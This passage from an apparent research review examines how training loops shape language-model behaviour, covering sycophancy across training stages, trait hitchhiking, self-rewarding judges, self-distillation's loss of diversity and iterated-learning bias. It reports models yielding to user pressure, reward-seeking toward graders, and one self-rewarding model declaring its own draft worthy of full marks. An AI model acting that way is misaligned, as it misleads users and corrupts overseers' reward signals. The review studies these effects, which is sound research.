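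| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues stress that models already had at least 92% of their later score before preference training began. This percentage makes their case look stronger because it includes the base model's score. On the Perez benchmark, Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. The ELEPHANT results support their conclusion better, since nearly all of the rise happened before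 preference training.

They also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal activations, they found a direction that made answers more sycophantic when strengthened, and they measured how strongly training examples activated it. On this measure, preference data scored no higher than fine-tuning data for two of the three models, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But in all three families, the preferred responses scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push towards sycophancy.

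Yang and colleagues also note that much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had gone through preference training. This matters for any loop, because a habit that human raters rewarded in one model could reach another through ordinary fine-tuning examples. A stage-by-stage comparison would then attribute the habit to fine-tuning.

### Two behaviours under one name

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, and in the other, the user objected after the model had answered.

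The first test used two quantities, both measured in log-odds. The lead is how strongly the model prefers its own answer to the one in the claim, and the push is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Later training made models' leads over their second choice about two to twenty times larger. A trained model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even when the push is equally large.

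Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to some speakers than to others. They made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor influences the model more than an unreliable stranger, across five pairs of base and released models and four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the difference between speakers had the same direction before and after later training.

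Models gave in to objections in a different pattern. The researchers replied to correct answers with a doubt that offered no reason and no alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their answers, abandoning at most 20% in nearly every group of questions. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

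These results seem to contradict the SycEval scores, on which base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers. The form of the objection probably explains much of the gap. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from a simple objection to arguments and citations. Tülu 3 starts from a base version of Llama 3.1, which scored 59% on SycEval and switched answers about half the time when Yao and colleagues named an alternative in their objection. Yao and colleagues also cite findings that are harder to reconcile. Genadi and colleagues found that smaller base models abandoned about half their answers under a bare challenge, and Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give in grew mainly during preference training.

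These measurements do not contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which covers when optimisation raises sycophancy, not where sycophancy began. Their own figures imply a mixed outcome, with the reward favouring correction on most prompts. How much each training stage contributes to the final behaviour is still disputed, and the three open models that Yang and colleagues traced cannot settle this for larger models with private training data. A self-training loop starts from a model that has already been through these stages, and whether the model's sycophancy then grows depends on what the loop's judge rewards.

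### Traits that spread without being rewarded

The largest late increase in the table above came during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, rather than during fine-tuning or preference training. OLMo 3's score on the Perez benchmark rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during this last stage. A reward for correct answers can still favour agreement if the two tend to occur together.

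Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the change in a trait to its association with reproductive success. Let s be the score of a response on some trait, and ω its probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the response itself, the average changes by exactly

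Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two under the old model. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, this equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average ω between responses with the trait and those without. The formula for agreement above is a special case. The reward does not have to mention the trait. It only has to favour responses that happen to have it.

The researchers tested the idea on sycophancy with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions while a note in the prompt suggested an option, and it earned a reward only for correct answers. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, with three runs at each setting. After 100 updates, they measured how much a wrong suggestion changed the model's answers to 512 other questions.

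When suggestions were right 50% of the time, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Two of the three runs did so at 75%, and two of the three at 90%. At 10% and 25%, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. A threshold above 25% makes sense for questions with four options, since a random guess is right 25% of the time and copying the suggestion beats guessing only if the suggestion is right more often than that.

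Copying was still far from the best strategy, because a model trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions. In the idealised loop of Ferbach and colleagues, calculation would eventually have replaced copying. But a model that always copies gives the same answer in all eight of its responses to a question, so training produces no update, as with a unanimous vote. This probably explains how a run could remain stuck on copying.

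The covariance, summed over all updates, matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average in every condition. This is more a check on the calculation than a prediction, because computing ω requires the model that the update has already produced. Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a larger model during training on mathematics problems. Most features that were initially associated with correct answers became stronger, but they levelled off within three to five updates while accuracy kept rising. A feature's association with reward can therefore fade well before the model has learned the task.

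Researchers at several AI companies and research groups are trying to turn such accounts into predictions. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and produces it. Training can reinforce a general strategy on every kind of task, but a narrow habit only on the kind where it works. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking similarly came to dominate when training was varied enough, even when it started out rarer.

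Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught different checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users. Checkpoints with more reinforcement learning favoured the grader's preferences more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on OLMo 3 and did not find the effect.

### When the model judges its own responses

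In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the model scores its own responses. The loop can act like outside selection if the model can recognise a good correction more reliably than it can produce one. Responses that hold firm can then come to dominate even if they start as a minority. If the scores only follow the model's own probabilities, the loop acts like likelihood sharpening and favours responses that were already likely.

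*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu et al., 2024) describes an early form of this problem. Six language models overrated their own output, and the bias grew as they repeatedly revised their text using their own feedback. The experiments did not change the models' weights. In a training loop, overrating everything equally would do no harm, because training on preference pairs or group averages depends only on differences between scores. The harm comes from overrating some behaviours more than others. For instance, a judge that defers to users might give higher scores to answers that agree with the user's opinion in the prompt.

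An informal experiment from October 2026 shows how unstable such a judge can become. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had Qwen3.5-2B answer 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and then choose its own reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The rating reply itself earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly encourage high ratings. Ratings were already high in a test before training, when 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number gave a 9.

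All 60 runs used the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models differed somewhat. Some claimed human-like feelings, one style resembled a party loyalist's, and another was a stream of hyphenated nonsense. One model learned to announce in its answer that the draft was complete and deserved full marks. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and it included no outside ratings to measure the model's bias. Still, this divergence is to be expected when the same weights produce both answers and scores, because a chance change in what the model writes can also change what it rates highly, and the next update builds on both.

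## When the teacher is the same model with a hint

On-policy self-distillation also uses one model both to write answers and to score them, but the copy that scores them, called the teacher, has a hint in its prompt. The copy that writes the answers, called the student, is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it has just written. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The student makes several attempts at a question, and a checker identifies the correct ones or returns feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. A correct attempt or the feedback then becomes the teacher's hint.

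An attempt of 1,000 tokens therefore receives 1,000 corrections, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually gives it a single reward. The method also needs no stronger model. However, every correction depends on how the hint changes the model's own probabilities. If a hint makes some correct answers more likely than others, the student learns to produce those answers more often, even though the checker scores them all the same.

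### How a hint changes the odds between two correct answers

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) works out this effect for hints that consist of one correct answer, called a demonstration. Suppose the original model π₀ gives one correct answer, y₁, k times the probability of another, y₂. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would keep this ratio at k, because both answers earn the same reward.

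The self-distilled student instead minimizes its average divergence from the teacher over all demonstrations d, plus β times its divergence from the original model. At the optimum, the log-probability of an answer is, up to a constant, a weighted average of its log-probabilities with and without the hint. The new probability is proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp( E_d[ i(y; d | x) ] / (1 + β) ),

where E_d is the average over demonstrations and

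i(y; d | x) = log( π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x) ).

This last quantity is the pointwise conditional mutual information between the answer and the demonstration. It measures how much the demonstration raises the answer's log-probability. If the demonstration raises an answer's probability from 2% to 6%, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. The value is negative if the demonstration makes the answer less likely.

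The ratio between the two correct answers becomes

k · exp( E_d[ i(y₁; d | x) − i(y₂; d | x) ] / (1 + β) ).

If y₁ is already more likely than y₂, self-distillation sharpens the distribution between them exactly when demonstrations raise the log-probability of y₁ more on average. If they raise both equally, the ratio stays at k. If they raise y₂ more, the ratio falls, and y₂ can become the more likely answer.

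Nicolicioiu and colleagues expect sharpening to be common because a model that samples demonstrations from its own correct answers will mostly sample the approach it already favours. Suppose one approach is three times as likely as another, and a demonstration of either multiplies that approach's odds by 9. The more likely approach then supplies three quarters of the demonstrations, and with β = 0 the ratio rises from 3 to 9. The ratio would stay at 3 if each approach supplied half of the demonstrations, and fall to 1 if the rarer approach supplied three quarters.

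How much each demonstration changes the model matters as well as how often it appears. A demonstration of the common approach may change little, because the model would probably have used that approach anyway. If it doubled the odds of the common approach, while a demonstration of the rare approach multiplied the rare approach's odds by 20, the ratio would fall from 3 to about 2.4. So the formula alone does not show that self-distillation reduces variety in practice.

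The same calculation applies to the model that gives in with probability 0.55 if the checker accepts both behaviours, for instance because it only tests the response's format. About 55% of the demonstrations then show the model giving in. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own behaviour by 9 and β = 0, the probability of giving in rises to 60% after one round. If every round uses the latest model as both the teacher and the source of demonstrations, the probability rises to 71%, 86%, 97% and over 99% in the next four rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study how renewing the teacher in this way affects refusals.

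A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop this growth. With a renewed teacher, the probability of giving in settles at about 85% when β = 1 and about 56% when β = 10.

### Two equally good regions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the prediction on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, divided into four equal regions. Actions in the first and third regions earned a reward, and the starting distribution slightly favoured one of the two. To imitate the effect of a hint, they sampled a correct action and multiplied the student's probabilities by a bell curve centred on it, so that nearby actions became more likely.

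They compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others for the same question. GRPO kept both rewarded regions whenever the KL penalty was above zero. Self-distillation moved all the probability to the region that started slightly ahead, at every penalty strength they tried. More of the correct samples came from that region, so more of the demonstrations did too, which increased its lead.

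The conclusion that no penalty can undo this loop is too strong. A bell curve gives almost no probability to distant actions, so a demonstration from one region practically rules out actions from the other. With weaker hints, as in the calculation for the model at 0.55, a large penalty keeps both behaviours close to their original probabilities.

### Finding a path through a graph

The graph experiment used a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a task in which the researchers could count strategies exactly. Each prompt described a graph with several chains of nodes leading away from a central start. All the nodes in a chain belonged to one concept, such as birds or fruits. Two endpoints had the target's name, and the model earned a reward for any valid path to either. Some paths had 11 nodes and others had 15, so the model could succeed by learning only the easier, shorter ones.

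They trained on about 16,000 graphs for 1,000 steps, with four attempts per graph. The first test set resembled the training graphs. In the second, every path had 20 nodes. In the third, every path had 11 nodes, but the researchers had removed an edge from the chains leading to one of the targets, so a model that relied on one kind of route could fail.

The self-distilled model had good pass@1 on graphs like those in training, and the best pass@1 of any method on the larger graphs. But extra attempts improved its results little, and it failed almost completely on the graphs with missing edges. It also used the fewest concepts across 64 attempts at the same graph. Ordinary GRPO used more, and GRPO with an extra reward for differing from the other attempts used the most.

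Nicolicioiu and colleagues also took demonstrations from models trained with the diversity reward and built several sets with different amounts of variety. Every student trained on these sets did well on graphs like those in training but used few concepts, however varied its demonstrations were. This result is evidence against the conclusion Robert and Qader draw from the same work, that demonstrations should be diverse as well as correct.

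The frequency of demonstrations alone does not easily explain this result. Perhaps demonstrations of easy routes affect the model more strongly. The teacher may also have contributed. The formula assumes that the teacher stays frozen at the original model, but in the experiments it was a moving average of the student's recent weights, so it could pick up the student's growing preference for easy routes.

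### Science questions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The student made eight attempts at each question, and the researchers ran each configuration three times. In one version the teacher saw a single correct attempt. In another, three teachers each saw a different correct attempt and the training averaged their corrections. These are the average scores over the four subjects, in percent:

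| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7 | 75.3 |

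The largest gap was in biology with Olmo. Allowing sixteen attempts instead of one raised the GRPO model's score from 50.2% to 80.9%, while the score of the model with one demonstration rose only from 53.4% to 56.4%. Materials science with Olmo was an exception, with self-distillation ahead on both measures.

In the original paper, the first and third rows of this table compare two trained models, one trained with GRPO and the other with self-distillation. The self-distilled model gained less from extra attempts than the GRPO model did. Robert and Qader quote the rows as a change caused by self-distillation, with pass@1 rising from 71.9% to 73.4% and pass@16 falling from 83.6% to 78.5%, but the figures don't show that the self-distilled model's pass@16 fell during training.

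Multiple-choice scores are also an imperfect measure of variety. With four options, a model guessing at random would reach a pass@16 of 99%. Part of the GRPO models' advantage may therefore come from uncertainty about which option to choose rather than a wider range of reasoning. The graph task is better evidence because random guessing rarely finds a valid path.

In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on programming problems with SDPO and then sampled eight programs per training problem. The programs had fewer distinct structures than those from the model before training or from one trained with GRPO. Over 200 steps, SDPO lowered the accuracy of three models on new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 percentage points, while GRPO raised it by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6. The earlier gains Hübotter and colleagues reported on this benchmark came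 from testing on the training problems, with some of the test cases held back.

### Why token entropy can miss the loss

Developers often monitor variety using token entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It is easy to compute during training, but it doesn't distinguish variety in strategy from variety in wording.

A model that always uses the same strategy can have ten times the entropy per token of a model that uses four. Suppose the first model chooses between two equally likely words at 20 points in a 200-token answer. Its total entropy is 20 bits, or 0.1 bits per token. The second model chooses evenly among four strategies at its first token and then writes a fixed text for each, so that every answer is also 200 tokens long. Its total entropy is 2 bits, or 0.01 bits per token.

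Nicolicioiu and colleagues found this kind of mismatch. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the graph task, the self-distilled model had the lowest entropy and the least variety, but entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from GRPO with the diversity reward, even though the model trained with the reward used clearly more concepts. A developer who wants to know whether strategies are disappearing therefore has to count strategies or measure pass@k.

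### How the choice of divergence affects the loss

The effect of self-distillation also depends on how training measures the gap between student and teacher. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives different results depending on its direction. Forward KL averages log(teacher probability/student probability) over tokens drawn from the teacher, which heavily penalizes a student that gives low probability to a token the teacher makes likely. Reverse KL averages log(student probability/teacher probability) over tokens drawn from the student. It mainly penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, so the student can concentrate on one of the teacher's likely options and give little probability to the rest.

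The difference is easy to calculate for the model at 0.55 if a single token decides between the two behaviours. With several demonstrations and β = 0, forward KL makes the student copy the average of the teacher's probabilities, while reverse KL makes it average their logarithms. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own behaviour by 9, as before, one round raises the probability of giving in from 55% to 56% under forward KL and to 60% under reverse KL. With a renewed teacher, forward KL needs five rounds to reach 60%, so in this example it slows the growth but does not stop it.

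Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove a more general result. If training with forward KL has reached a local optimum, then on average

student entropy = teacher entropy + remaining forward KL divergence.

The student's entropy therefore cannot be lower than the teacher's. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, but can raise it if the teacher is very hard to imitate. The two directions of KL produce nearly the same updates when the student starts close to the teacher and can match it, so the choice between them makes little difference in that case.

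They tested this by training a small Qwen3 base model, the student, to imitate larger teacher models on mathematics. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was much smaller than that of the choice of KL. This suggests that training on the model's own answers does not by itself explain the low entropy researchers often see in on-policy distillation.

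For self-distillation, they trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on the chemistry questions and varied a setting that interpolates between forward and reverse KL. Entropy fell steadily as they moved towards reverse KL and collapsed with pure reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher always had the student's latest weights, because each loss of entropy in the student passed into the next teacher. Using a slower moving average of the student's weights for the teacher prevented this, as did freezing the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues' default settings, an even mixture of forward and reverse KL and a moving average, also kept entropy stable.

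In longer runs with a smaller model on school mathematics, only pure forward KL produced a model with more entropy than the original. So the settings with the highest entropy are not necessarily the most accurate. On chemistry, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between settings as long as entropy did not collapse.

Zucchet and Linderman show that the divergence can offset a loss of entropy. They did not measure pass@k or count distinct solutions. Entropy can stay high while variety falls, so it is unclear whether the same settings also preserve rare strategies.

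### Is the hint to blame?

Robert and Qader define collapse as a progressive narrowing of the reasoning paths a model can produce. They distinguish causes that exist without any hint from the possible cause that the hint adds in self-distillation. Even without a hint, reinforcement learning can narrow a model's reasoning strategies by making one correct answer more likely at the expense of others, and finite samples can miss rare answers by chance. They argue that the direction of the divergence cannot fully explain the narrowing, because the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* uses forward KL, which favours covering all of the teacher's options.

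The main evidence against using the hint comes from *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which examined individual tokens in mathematical reasoning. A teacher that had the solution gave more probability to words that followed naturally from it, such as "Given" and "holds", and less to words that a model uses when it starts to reconsider, such as "Wait" and "Maybe". Training towards this teacher therefore makes the student less likely to explore alternatives, which it still needs to do when it doesn't have the solution.

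Adding this signal to GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 57.4% to 30.6%. Reversing the signal, so that the student moved away from the teacher, raised the score to 65.7%. The reversed version still scored higher than GRPO at pass@32 on the hardest benchmark, which suggests that its gain in accuracy did not come from reducing the variety of its answers.

The effect on entropy was less consistent. With the normal signal, entropy fell to about 0.1 nats per token in one model (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and rose above 1 in another. Shen and colleagues attribute both changes to the bias towards words that the solution implies, but the rise would be unexpected if hints always concentrated probability.

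Adhinarta and colleagues cast doubt on how much the content of the hint matters. They repeated the method from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* with Qwen3-8B, which can write out long reasoning before answering or answer more directly. The teacher used the long-reasoning mode and the student did not. Training raised the student's average score on three mathematics competitions from 19.3% to 33.1% when the teacher had the correct solution, 33.2% when it had the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when it had no solution. When the teacher also answered directly, scores stayed between 19.1% and 20.4%, which indicates that the student had mainly learned the teacher's long-reasoning style.

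This result does not directly contradict Shen and colleagues' findings, because their teacher also received feedback on whether the attempt was correct, and their training combined self-distillation with GRPO. It shows that a change after self-distillation may be unrelated to the hint's content. Adhinarta and colleagues measured accuracy rather than variety in this experiment, so it does not show what narrows a model's strategies.

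Experiments that remove the hint, or give it to both copies, suggest that the loss of variety has more than one cause. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave extra information to only the teacher, only the student, or both. Performance improved slightly at first and then declined as entropy collapsed when only one had the information, but the early advantage disappeared when both had it. The gap in information therefore seems to matter. However, *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) reports a loss of variety in ordinary distillation, where the teacher is a different model. A student with four billion parameters reached a pass@16 of 65.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 73.3% for its teacher. On the 2024 competition, the scores were 78.7% and 80.0%, a difference of less than one problem out of thirty.

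Robert and Qader suggest testing the hint's role by comparing different kinds of hint. If their account is right, hints that directly imply the words of the answer should narrow the student more than hints that give only a plan or a list of criteria. They found no study that tested this prediction. Such a study would need to change the hint while keeping the divergence and the teacher's update rule fixed, because Zucchet and Linderman found that either one alone can make entropy collapse.

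## The pull towards what the learner finds natural

A loop can also move in a consistent direction without a judge, a vote or a hint. Learners reproduce some patterns better than others, and small errors in the same direction add up when each model learns from the last. Researchers who study how languages change call such a chain iterated learning. Each learner observes examples from the previous learner, works out what produced them, and generates examples for the next. The theory predicts that the outcome can depend more on the learner than on the data that started the chain.

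The theory usually assumes a Bayesian learner. Such a learner considers several hypotheses h about what produced its data d. It starts with a prior probability P(h) for each one and updates it according to how well the hypothesis explains the data:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) · P(h).

The result, P(h | d), is the posterior probability. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a hypothesis. The learner needs few examples to pick up a pattern with a high prior. The prior may be high because of earlier training, a limited memory or the learning method itself.

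### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose every learner considers two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A learner that adopts A sends the signal "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, and a learner that adopts B does the reverse. Each learner sees two signals from its predecessor, adopts a hypothesis and sends two signals to its successor.

The posterior probability of A is 99% after two "a" signals and 2% after two "b" signals. A mixed pair is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it leaves the probability at 60%.

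The learner must still use these probabilities to choose a hypothesis. A sampler adopts each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so it adopts A after 60% of mixed pairs. A maximiser adopts the more probable hypothesis, so it adopts A after every mixed pair.

A chain of maximisers therefore switches from A to B only when a learner that holds A sends two "b" signals, which has a probability of 1%. It switches from B to A when a learner that holds B sends a mixed pair (18%) or two "a" signals (1%). In the long run, switches in the two directions must balance, so the share of learners that hold A is

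0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 95%.

For samplers, the probabilities of switching are 8.8% from A to B and 13.3% from B to A, which balance at 60%. The table gives the probability that a learner holds A in a chain whose first learner held B:

| Generations after the first learner | Samplers, prior 0.51 | Samplers, prior 0.6 | Maximisers, prior 0.51 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% | 34% |
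| 4 | 32% | 38% | 56% |
| 8 | 44% | 52% | 79% |
| 16 | 50% | 59% | 92% |
| Long run | 51% | 60% | 95% |

Maximisers end at 95% with either prior because even a slight preference for A makes them choose it when they see a mixed pair. The same is true for any prior between 0.5 and about 0.988. Above that, the preference is strong enough that they choose A even after two "b" signals.

### Returning to the prior or exaggerating it

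Griffiths and Kalish proved that samplers end at their prior for any set of hypotheses and any amount of data. To see why, suppose that one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. Its data d then appear with probability P(d), the average over the prior, and the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h),

where both sums run over all possible data. The prior therefore reproduces itself. A chain that starts elsewhere moves towards it, because every learner applies the same prior again while the influence of the original data fades. The proof requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If learners never sent a misleading or ambiguous signal, the chain would keep its first hypothesis forever.

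*Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) shows how far maximisers can exaggerate a prior. In its model, a language assigns one of four classes, such as verb endings, to each of four meanings. A fully regular language uses the same class for all four. The prior only slightly favoured regularity, giving each fully regular language a probability of 0.58% and each fully irregular one 0.34%. The four fully regular languages, out of 256 possible languages, together had 2.3% of the prior probability. Yet chains of maximisers spent 84% of their time in these four languages when each learner saw three examples, and 58% when each saw ten. The results usually depended on which languages the prior ranked highest, not on how strongly it favoured them.

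The researchers then made some meanings more common than others. Irregular forms survived mainly for common meanings, because learners saw enough examples to learn them. For rare meanings, learners more often used the regular pattern. Similarly, a behaviour that appears in few training examples may disappear by chance, or a learner may see too little of it and replace it with a default.

### The bias needs ambiguous data

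A maximiser's preference affects its choice only when the data are ambiguous. If each learner in the two-hypothesis chain saw one signal instead of two, no data would be ambiguous. A maximiser with a prior of 0.6 would follow the signal, and the chain would spend half its time in each hypothesis. In a similar example from Griffiths and Kalish, learners choose between two languages that may agree about some objects. Their formula gives the same even split when the languages never agree.

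The chain also changes more slowly when each learner sees more data. With two signals per generation, both kinds of learner halve the distance to their long-run share about every three generations. With ten signals, this takes more than 300 generations, because a learner rarely misidentifies its predecessor's hypothesis. Samplers still end at 60% and maximisers at 92%, but few training loops would run long enough to get there. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that lengthening training slightly and steadily from one generation to the next can preserve what the first learner taught.

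### A bias can defeat the majority

Likelihood sharpening and majority voting strengthen whichever behaviour already leads by their own measure. The learner's bias can instead make a less common behaviour overtake the leading one. In the table above, the first learner held B and most of its signals supported B. With maximisers, A still became more common than B by the fourth generation, even when the prior for A was only 0.51.

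In a restarted loop of language models, much of the bias comes from the original model, because training usually stops before the model fits the new data perfectly. Suppose that the original model gives in with probability 0.55, and that developers fine-tune a copy until it gives in 90% of the time. They use the copy's responses to train the original model, use the result's responses to train the original model again, and so on. If each round covers 90% of the distance from 0.55 to the rate in the data, the rate of giving in after t rounds is

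0.55 + 0.35 · 0.9ᵗ.

The implanted trait fades to 76% after five rounds, 67% after ten and 59% after twenty. If the developers had instead trained the copy to hold firm 90% of the time, after 21 rounds of the same loop the model would again give in more often than it held firm. A continued loop doesn't have this pull, so incomplete training leaves the average rate unchanged.

The pull in this calculation leads only back to 55%, so the original model's mild lean does not grow. It would grow only if training favoured one behaviour, for instance because agreement follows a few simple patterns while corrections depend on the facts of each case. Loops that pass data between different models are harder to predict because they have no single prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes earlier work in which chains of mixed learners came to express the stronger biases.

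### From Bayesian learners to language models

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to language models. In their account, a model that reads or trains on another model's outputs infers a hidden hypothesis about them, which might be an explicit rule or a habit, such as writing concisely. They add a filter between learning and producing new data to represent feedback from people, a program or another model. The filter rules out hypotheses that fail at some task.

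Their main theorem assumes that all learners share a prior, always choose the most probable hypothesis that passes the filter, and see enough examples. Under these assumptions, the chain becomes certain of a single hypothesis, which is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local maximum, among the hypotheses that pass. They call this growth of bias inevitable when a model keeps learning from its own samples.

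The two-hypothesis chain shows that this conclusion is too broad. Samplers do not become certain of A, and maximisers with two signals hold B 5% of the time. Larger samples do not solve the problem, because maximisers then recover their predecessor's hypothesis almost every time, and a chain that starts at B stays there for very long. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that very large samples slow the chain. The theorem fits better when hypotheses vary continuously, for example when each is a different rate of giving in, because the prior can then shift the learner's estimate slightly in every round.

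Their link to language models depends on a second theorem, which treats a model that learns from examples in its prompt as if it chose the most probable hypothesis and then generated data from it. But an ideal Bayesian model would average its predictions over all the hypotheses, and Griffiths and Kalish show that this produces the same chain of data as sampling a hypothesis. Such a model would return to its prior instead of exaggerating it. Sampling a hypothesis and choosing the most probable one may give almost identical results in any one round, when the examples leave little doubt, but still lead to 60% and 92% respectively in the long run. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real models exaggerate their biases.

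Ren and colleagues first tested four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, on a game in which certain objects turn on a light. In each round, the model read a few examples, guessed a rule, and wrote new examples for the next round. A rule labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there were 243 possible rules. The model's uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero over the rounds, as the theorem predicts.

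To create a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. The stronger they made this false hint, the faster the chain settled on a rule in which the screen was off. When the original examples favoured the true rule only weakly, five of the six hint strengths they tried led the chain to certainty that the screen was off.

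They then used a program to check each proposed rule against eight original examples. With this check, the final rules explained an average of 6.5 to 7.7 examples, depending on the model, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 without it. But the share of chains that ended with the screen off rose for three models and stayed the same for the fourth. A rule with the screen off could explain all eight examples, so it could pass the check. Similarly, a filter that tests only whether answers are correct lets the learner choose between equally correct styles.

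In another experiment, a minority behaviour took over. A model read 20 acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. Language models tend to prefer common words. When four of the original 20 acronyms were common words, such acronyms made up 94% of the final output, compared with 44% when only two were. Even when the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words to the next round, the share of common words ended at or above its starting level in four of the five versions of the test.

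The model's weights never changed in these experiments, so Ren and colleagues also ran DPO on Llama 2, with another language model choosing the more helpful response in each pair. Responses grew much longer than those of the fine-tuned starting model, and instructing the judge to prefer concise answers limited this growth. This shows that a loop can amplify a habit while the model's weights change, but not that the learner's own prior was responsible, because the judge may also have tended to choose longer answers.

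### Ten generations in three languages

Guo and colleagues chose a restarted loop so that every learner would start with the same prior, and used it to test five predictions of the theory on ordinary text. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after ten generations without a filter:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety and the most common quarter 88% |
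| Word forms become more regular | The share of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, 0.48 to 0.70 in German and 0.71 to 0.91 in Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | Rhetorical questions and similar constructions lasted 4.2 generations on average, and basic sentence patterns 8.7 |
| The match between meaning and structure first improves and then declines | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 |
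| Word frequencies narrow | The exponent of the frequency curve fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

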